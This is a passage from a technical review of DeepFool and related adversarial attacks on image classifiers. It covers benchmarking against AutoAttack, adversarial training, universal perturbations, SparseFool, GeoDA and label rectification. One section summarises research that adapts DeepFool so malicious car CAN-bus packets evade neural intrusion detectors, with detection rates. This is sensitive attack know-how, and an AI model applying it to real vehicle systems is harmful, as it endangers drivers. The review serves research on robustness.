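The scores somewhat favour the combinations, because the reference perturbations come from the same pool as the combinations and AutoAttack's curve is made of straight lines between results at ten perturbation sizes. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

Comparing robust accuracy at the standard perturbation size avoids both problems, although AutoAttack, unlike the combinations, is designed for this kind of test. In ℓ₂, the combinations lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, and even the 4,000-pass version was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 networks. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points. The combinations also give robust accuracy at every perturbation size for a fixed amount of computation, whereas AutoAttack needs another run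 for each size.

The whole curve matters for ranking defences. When *Adversarial Frontiers* varied AutoAttack's ℓ₂ budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. The proposed alternative ranks each network by the area under its curve, relative to a hypothetical best defence whose distance for each image is the largest measured on any of the networks. The ranking still depends on the norm, as one network ranked first in ℓ∞ and 16th in ℓ₂.

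A combination of attacks that takes little compute may be enough to reject a new defence. If the new defence's curve is already below an established defence's after 4,000 passes, the remaining 8,000 cannot raise it. This does not prove that the established defence is better, because a stronger attack might lower its curve too.

### What DeepFool's absence from the pool means

The pool leaves out DeepFool, FAB and SuperDeepFool, and *Adversarial Frontiers* gives no reason. The results show that a strong ℓ₂ test doesn't need an attack that projects onto a polyhedron. The pool was compared with AutoAttack, which includes FAB as one of its four attacks.

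The results don't show whether these attacks would have been useful in the pool, because they were never candidates in the greedy procedure. The procedure favors improvement per pass and allocates passes in blocks of at least 100, more than SuperDeepFool usually needs, so it might have selected that attack. But SuperDeepFool's perturbations might also have duplicated those of ALMA or PDGD, as DDN's apparently did.

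### SuperDeepFool's claim to the best balance

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues claim that SuperDeepFool finds smaller perturbations than existing minimum-norm attacks, with less computation. ALMA came closest in their tests. On standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, its median perturbation was 0.10 with 100 gradients, while SuperDeepFool's was 0.09 with 25 gradients on CIFAR-10 and 37 on ImageNet. On a defended MNIST network, ALMA found smaller perturbations (1.26 against 1.37) but used 1,000 gradients instead of 52.

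They ran the competing attacks for 100 or 1,000 iterations and reported the better result, so the comparison doesn't show how well these attacks do with 25 or 50. Pintor and colleagues measured how many forward passes an attack needs to come within 10% of its result after 1,000. On three defended CIFAR-10 networks, DDN needed 4 to 20 and FMN 7 to 28, which suggests that much of a 100-iteration run may be unnecessary. These counts may be optimistic, since the main experiments chose the best settings for each image from 10 to 16 runs. On a defended MNIST network, FMN needed 190 passes and DDN 474, so SuperDeepFool probably does need less computation on difficult networks.

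The sizes reported for DDN also look too large. On ImageNet, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a median of 0.17 for DDN and 0.10 for FMN, although DDN ranks above FMN in AttackBench. One possible cause is rounding, since DDN can round pixel values to the 256 levels of an 8-bit image at every step. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by about 0.0003, while adjacent levels are 0.0039 apart. Rounding would erase most of the perturbation and force DDN to make larger changes. AttackBench lists two AdvLib versions of DDN, one labelled "NQ", apparently for "no quantisation". On one defended network, the NQ version scored 98.0 and the other 82.4.

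Settings may also have affected the MNIST results. Pintor and colleagues ran DDN with one setting for all images on a network that seems to come from the same defence, and its median perturbation was 1.15. This is smaller than both the 1.46 that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report for DDN and SuperDeepFool's 1.37, although the two networks may not be identical.

An independent test at equal budgets would help settle the matter, but neither AttackBench nor *Adversarial Frontiers* includes SuperDeepFool. The evidence that it needs little computation is stronger than the evidence that it finds smaller perturbations than other attacks.

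### Choosing an attack by budget

DeepFool normally stops at its first success, so allowing it more passes doesn't improve its result. On AttackBench's undefended network, the original code used 28 of its 2,000 allowed passes and scored 67.2, while DDN used all 2,000 and scored 98.0. Using the remaining passes to run DeepFool another 70 times would not have helped, because it takes the same steps from the same image every time. Pintor and colleagues write that DeepFool and a related attack are "fast but do not converge to competitive solutions".

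The order can reverse when the attacks are limited to few passes. An attack that adjusts its radius or penalty gradually may not yet have found a short perturbation, or any adversarial example. On the defended MNIST network in Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' tests, cutting FMN from 1,000 iterations to 100 lowered its fooling rate from 89% to 68%, and the same cut made ALMA's median perturbation four times as long. SuperDeepFool changed every label on that network with an average of 52 gradients. However, the number of gradients it needs varies from image to image, and the user can't set it in advance. Stopping a run early may leave the image with its original label.

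With a few dozen gradients per image, SuperDeepFool is therefore a sensible choice, as is DeepFool with a line search if a rough distance is enough. With several hundred to 2,000 passes, DDN is a good default for ℓ₂, preferably without rounding. For ℓ∞, APGD with a search over perturbation budgets scored highest in AttackBench on CIFAR-10, at 97.6 for the targeted version. With several thousand passes, combining different attacks works better than running one attack for longer.

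DeepFool could also provide the starting point for FMN, which can start from any misclassified point and runs a ten-step binary search from there towards the original image before refining the perturbation. DeepFool would find that point with little computation, leaving the remaining passes for shortening the perturbation.

None of these choices is reliable when a defence makes gradients misleading. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that its pool of exclusively gradient-based attacks doesn't evaluate such defences faithfully. AutoAttack is partly protected because it includes Square, which needs no gradients.

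## Uses in training, measurement and other attacks

DeepFool finds fairly small perturbations using few gradient computations, which makes it practical for tasks that need thousands of adversarial examples. The original paper used it for one such task, training. Later researchers have used the attack for other purposes, or borrowed only its idea that the decision boundary is nearly flat close to an image.

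### Fine-tuning in 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained each of their four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs (passes through the training set) at half the earlier learning rate. They ran this training separately with DeepFool examples, FGSM examples and clean images. They computed the altered images once and reused them in all five epochs.

Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples raised robustness by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on the Network in Network (NIN) classifier. Fine-tuning on FGSM examples sometimes lowered it. The test errors on clean images also differed:

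| Network | Clean images | DeepFool examples | FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The gain from DeepFool examples on NIN is only 30 of the 10,000 test images, which could be chance, but on the CIFAR-10 LeNet it is 260 images. FGSM examples made every network worse and nearly doubled NIN's error. (The errors in the clean-image column are the same as before fine-tuning, so the extra clean epochs apparently changed nothing.)

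The authors attribute this to the size of FGSM's perturbations, which on the MNIST LeNet were, on average, as long as the image. A change of that size can turn a 1 into something a person would read as a 7, and the network then learns to call it a 1. To test this explanation, they doubled and tripled the lengths of DeepFool's perturbations, kept the directions, and fine-tuned a network on the resulting images. The larger the perturbations, the less robust the network became.

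This test supports the idea that the size of the perturbations matters, but a change in the image's true class is a less likely explanation on CIFAR-10. FGSM's perturbations on NIN had a norm only about an eighth of the image's, which would rarely change what the picture shows. The paper's other suggestion fits CIFAR-10 better, which is that the network trained for five epochs only on heavily altered images, unlike anything in the test set.

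The gains of 40% and 50% are also less certain than they look, because DeepFool itself produced the robustness scores. Fine-tuning could raise these scores by moving the network's boundary away from the images, or by making DeepFool worse at finding short perturbations. The earlier comparison of networks with and without max-pooling shows how large the second effect can be. The 2015 paper did not test the DeepFool-tuned networks with another attack.

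### What later adversarial training found

Adversarial training normally recomputes the examples as the weights change, so the network can't just learn to resist a fixed set of altered images. With recomputed examples, plain FGSM training in the *FastAT* benchmark described earlier gave a network some robustness to AutoAttack, though less than multi-step training did. The way the 2015 experiment used FGSM was therefore at least part of the reason it did harm.

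Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues returned to training on minimal perturbations, using SuperDeepFool, an attack that corrects the direction of DeepFool's perturbation. They trained a WRN-28-10 network on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, then for another 60 on SuperDeepFool examples, with the attack limited to six iterations and an ℓ₂ perturbation length of 2.6. They compared it with a published network trained similarly with DDN, an attack that adjusts a perturbation's length and direction separately.

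The new network had a clean accuracy of 90.8%, against about 89% for the DDN-trained one. The median length of the perturbations SuperDeepFool found was 1.01 on the new network and 0.73 on the other. DDN, FAB and ALMA also needed longer perturbations on the new network, so its added robustness extends beyond the attack used in training. FMN gave both networks a median of 1.43, but this is weak evidence that they are equally robust, because FMN missed much shorter perturbations on both.

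AutoAttack gives a more independent comparison. The authors ran it on 1,000 images at each perturbation size:

| Norm and size | Robust accuracy, DDN training | Robust accuracy, SuperDeepFool training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 6/255 | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.1% |
| ℓ∞, 10/255 | 17.6% | 25.4% |
| ℓ₂, 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| ℓ₂, 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| ℓ₂, 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| ℓ₂, 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% |

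SuperDeepFool training did better at every perturbation size, but its lead fell from 6.7 points at an ℓ₂ budget of 0.4 to only six images at the standard budget of 0.5. This drop is surprising, and the paper doesn't discuss it.

The paper's results support the conclusion that SuperDeepFool examples can train a somewhat more robust network than DDN examples did, though differences in the training recipe may also have contributed, since the DDN network came from an earlier project. The results don't support the abstract's broader claim of state-of-the-art robustness to minimal ℓ₂ perturbations. Another network in the paper's AutoAttack tests, trained by a different method, had a robust accuracy of 82.3% at the same budget and a clean accuracy of 95.7%.

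### One perturbation for many images

DeepFool computes a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Alhussein Fawzi, Omar Fawzi and Frossard used its steps to build a single vector v that changes the labels of most images. They set a maximum size for v, start from v = 0 and go through a set of training images:

1. Add v to the next image. If its label has changed, leave v alone and move on.
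2. Otherwise run DeepFool from the altered image to find the extra perturbation that changes its label.
3. Add this extra perturbation to v. If v is now too large, replace it with the closest vector of the permitted size.
4. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling rate, and stop once it is high enough.

A step that changes the label of one image may restore the original label of another, and the shortening in the third operation may also restore labels. The method therefore usually needs several passes, and it isn't guaranteed to reach the desired fooling rate. It looks for any universal perturbation within the size limit, not the smallest one.

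The main experiment used 10,000 ImageNet training images to build a vector for each of six classifiers, with each vector's ℓ∞ norm limited to 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. On the 50,000 validation images, which were not used to build the vectors, the fooling rates ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F.

The paper found that the directions perpendicular to the boundary are correlated across images, so a vector that combines the common directions can also fool the classifier on new images. A universal perturbation has to be much larger than DeepFool's perturbation for a typical image, because it must also reach boundaries that are further away and in directions less aligned with it.

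### SparseFool: changing few pixels

In the ℓ₁ norm, DeepFool's step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient. Over several steps this should produce a perturbation that touches few pixels, but the changes can be too large for a valid image. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) measured this problem on a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. The ℓ₁ version of DeepFool fooled the network on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, or about 19 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Clipping the results to valid values cut the fooling rate to 13%, and clipping at each step instead did not help.

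SparseFool gets around this by using the ℓ₂ version of DeepFool only to locate the boundary:

1. Run ℓ₂ DeepFool from the current image to find a boundary point.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit difference there, and treat the boundary as a hyperplane perpendicular to it.
3. Change the pixel value with the largest gradient until the image reaches the hyperplane or the value reaches its limit. If the image is still short of the hyperplane, continue with the next-largest gradient.
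4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the new image.

For example, suppose the pixel values are (0.5, 0.9), the gradient is (3, 4) and the score has to rise by 1. The second value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1, which adds 0.4 to the score. The first value must rise by 0.2 to add the other 0.6, so the result is (0.7, 1).

This perturbation has the smallest possible ℓ₁ norm for the hyperplane, 0.3, because the method uses the most effective pixel first. It doesn't change the fewest pixels, however, since raising the first value alone by 0.333 would also have been enough. Minimising the number of changed pixels directly is NP-hard for a neural network, so SparseFool uses the ℓ₁ norm as an easier substitute.

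The hyperplane approximates the decision boundary well only near the boundary point, and a few large changes can take the image far from that point. Modas and colleagues found that the procedure often failed to change the label for this reason. They therefore aim for a parallel hyperplane further into the other class, at λ times the distance to the boundary point. In tests with 4,000 ImageNet images and an Inception-v3 network, larger values of λ fooled the network more often than values close to 1 and took fewer iterations, sometimes only one, but changed more pixels. They also report that adversarial training made networks only slightly more resistant to SparseFool.

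### GeoDA: finding the boundary's direction from labels

All the methods above need gradients. In *GeoDA* (2020), Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Frossard and Dai kept the flat model of the boundary for a black-box attack that sees only the predicted label. It works in four steps:

1. Find any altered image with a new label, and use binary search between it and the original to find a boundary point.
2. Add many small random perturbations to the boundary point, and query the label each time.
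3. Add up the perturbations that gave a new label, subtract those that gave the original label, and divide by the number of queries. The result estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
4. Go back to the original image, move in this direction until the label changes, and use binary search to find the new boundary point. Repeat from the second step.

The third step works because, for a flat boundary, the components along the boundary cancel out on average, while the components across it all count in the same direction. Cancellation is slow in high dimensions, though. With Gaussian noise in d dimensions and N queries, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is about

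1/√(1 + πd/(2N)).

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions, so 1,000 queries give an estimate whose cosine with the true direction is only 0.06. GeoDA can improve on this by restricting the noise to smooth, low-frequency patterns. If these patterns span 5,000 dimensions, the same number of queries would give a cosine of 0.34, provided the true direction lies mostly within those dimensions.

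Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that SuperDeepFool resembles this procedure. Both find a boundary point, estimate the boundary's orientation there, and use it to correct the perturbation measured from the original image. For the ℓ₂ norm, *GeoDA* includes a proof that the attack converges to the minimal perturbation if the boundary's curvature is bounded. On a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier, the attack found smaller perturbations than two earlier label-only attacks, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, with the same number of queries.

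### Evading intrusion detection in vehicles

The control units in a car exchange data packets over a shared network called the CAN bus, which has no built-in way to check who sent a packet. Intrusion detectors therefore look for unusual traffic. Many use a neural network to reconstruct or predict the packets, treat its error as an anomaly score, and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

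*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) adapts DeepFool to alter malicious packets until the detector stops raising an alarm. The detector has no class logits, so the attack uses the anomaly score minus the threshold as the two-class score. A detector usually examines a window of about 40 packets, most of them legitimate, and the attacker can change only the injected ones. The attack therefore computes the usual DeepFool step, sets its entries for legitimate packets to zero, and rounds the rest to values that a packet can hold.

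Setting entries to zero after computing the step makes it too short. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4), the score has to change by 1, and only the first value may change. The full step is (0.12, 0.16), and without its second entry it closes only 36% of the gap. The shortest permitted step is (0.333, 0), which the attack could find by removing the second gradient entry before applying the formula. The iteration can make up for the short steps, but it takes more rounds, which matters for an attack that must keep up with live traffic. (The printed pseudocode also lacks the minus sign in the paper's formula, so as written it would raise the anomaly score.)

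The next table gives the share of malicious packets detected when the attacker had full access to the detector. These packets came from a fuzzy attack, which fills the signals with random values, and the researchers inserted them into traffic recorded from a real car. The ℓ₂ version of BIM takes repeated steps of fixed length along the gradient.

| Detector | Unaltered packets | ℓ₂ BIM | DeepFool |
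|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward autoencoder | 92% | 43% | 58% |
| CANdito, a recurrent autoencoder | 98% | 97% | 89% |
| Short LSTM predictor | 89% | 66% | 29% |
| Long LSTM predictor | 84% | 58% | 24% |
| Short GRU predictor | 90% | 69% | 35% |
| Long GRU predictor | 91% | 69% | 31% |

DeepFool was much more effective against the four predictors, but its perturbations were large. The largest change to a signal in each packet averaged 70% to 79% of the signal's full range, compared with 10% to 13% for BIM. Part of this difference may arise because the average covers all malicious packets and DeepFool got more of them past the detector.

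The result also depends on the kind of intrusion. When the malicious packets moved one signal gradually to a chosen value, BIM lowered detection more than DeepFool did on all six detectors. Longari and colleagues note that the altered packets often resembled normal traffic, so they escaped detection but lost their intended effect. On a second dataset with real injected packets, DeepFool was the only algorithm that evaded any detector.

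An outside attacker would not have the detector's gradients. To simulate this, the researchers computed perturbations on a substitute network trained on separate data. When the substitute and the target were both short LSTMs, DeepFool lowered detection of the fuzzy packets from 89% to 68%, compared with 29% when it had full access to the detector.

### An unsuccessful use: changing memorisation scores

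A training example's memorisation score measures how much training on that example raises a network's chance of labelling it correctly. If networks label the example correctly in 90% of training runs that include it and 30% of runs that leave it out, the score is 0.6. Some proposed data markets would pay more for examples with high scores, which would give sellers a reason to inflate the scores.

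Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, tested whether DeepFool could raise these scores, since a network might have to memorise images close to its decision boundary. They trained a classifier, ran unmodified DeepFool with the usual 2% overshoot on a random set of training images, kept the correct labels, and retrained with the altered images. Because exact scores require many training runs, they measured three substitutes that need less computation: the curvature of the loss, the network's confidence during training, and how easily an outsider could tell that the image was in the training set.

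DeepFool barely changed the average scores. With ten altered images and a ResNet-18 network, the changes were between −0.03 and 0.01 across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. A much cruder attack, which treats the image as a matrix and replaces it with its rescaled pseudoinverse, raised the scores by 0.20 to 0.79. Starting DeepFool from images the network already classified with low confidence made it only slightly more effective.

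Do and colleagues attribute the failure to how little DeepFool's images differ from the rest of the dataset. The geometry also suggests this explanation. DeepFool moves an image just across the boundary of one trained network, but another training run produces a different boundary. The image still looks like its class, so the new network can probably label it correctly without having trained on it. The pseudoinverse no longer looks like the original image, so a network can hardly learn its label except by memorising it.

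### Recovering the original label

If an attack stops just across the decision boundary, a second attack may bring the image back. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) used this in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* to recover the correct label of an image that a detector has already flagged as adversarial. They run DeepFool from the adversarial image until the label changes, then take the new label as their estimate of the original one. The algorithm is unchanged, but they use the label it reaches instead of the perturbation.

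They tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with seven untargeted attacks, using 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each combination. DeepFool recovered the original label in 91.3% to 100% of cases. BIM, and FGSM with a search for its step length, did about equally well, so the method depends more on the adversarial image being near the boundary than on DeepFool's particular steps.

The second perturbation was usually tiny. For DeepFool's adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, the first perturbation had an average length of 0.196 and the second 0.003, roughly what the 2% overshoot alone would require. On MNIST the averages were 1.80 and 0.32, which suggests that DeepFool had gone well past the boundary.

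A second attack can restore an adversarial image's original label without retracing the first attack's path. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool recovered 91.3% of the labels after LocalSearch, a black-box attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, even though the two attacks' perturbations were almost perpendicular. DeepFool only has to cross back into the original class at some point, and that class was usually the nearest.

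Targeted attacks can break this pattern, because the path back may lead through a third class. When the target was the classifier's fifth choice, DeepFool recovered 81% to 94% of the labels after Carlini–Wagner attacks. After targeted FGSM attacks, which made much larger changes, it recovered only 12% to 17%. An attacker who knew about the defence could therefore push images further past the boundary, though this would make the change more visible. Morimoto and colleagues also assume that every input is adversarial. If the detector flags a clean image, the second attack will replace its correct label with a wrong one.
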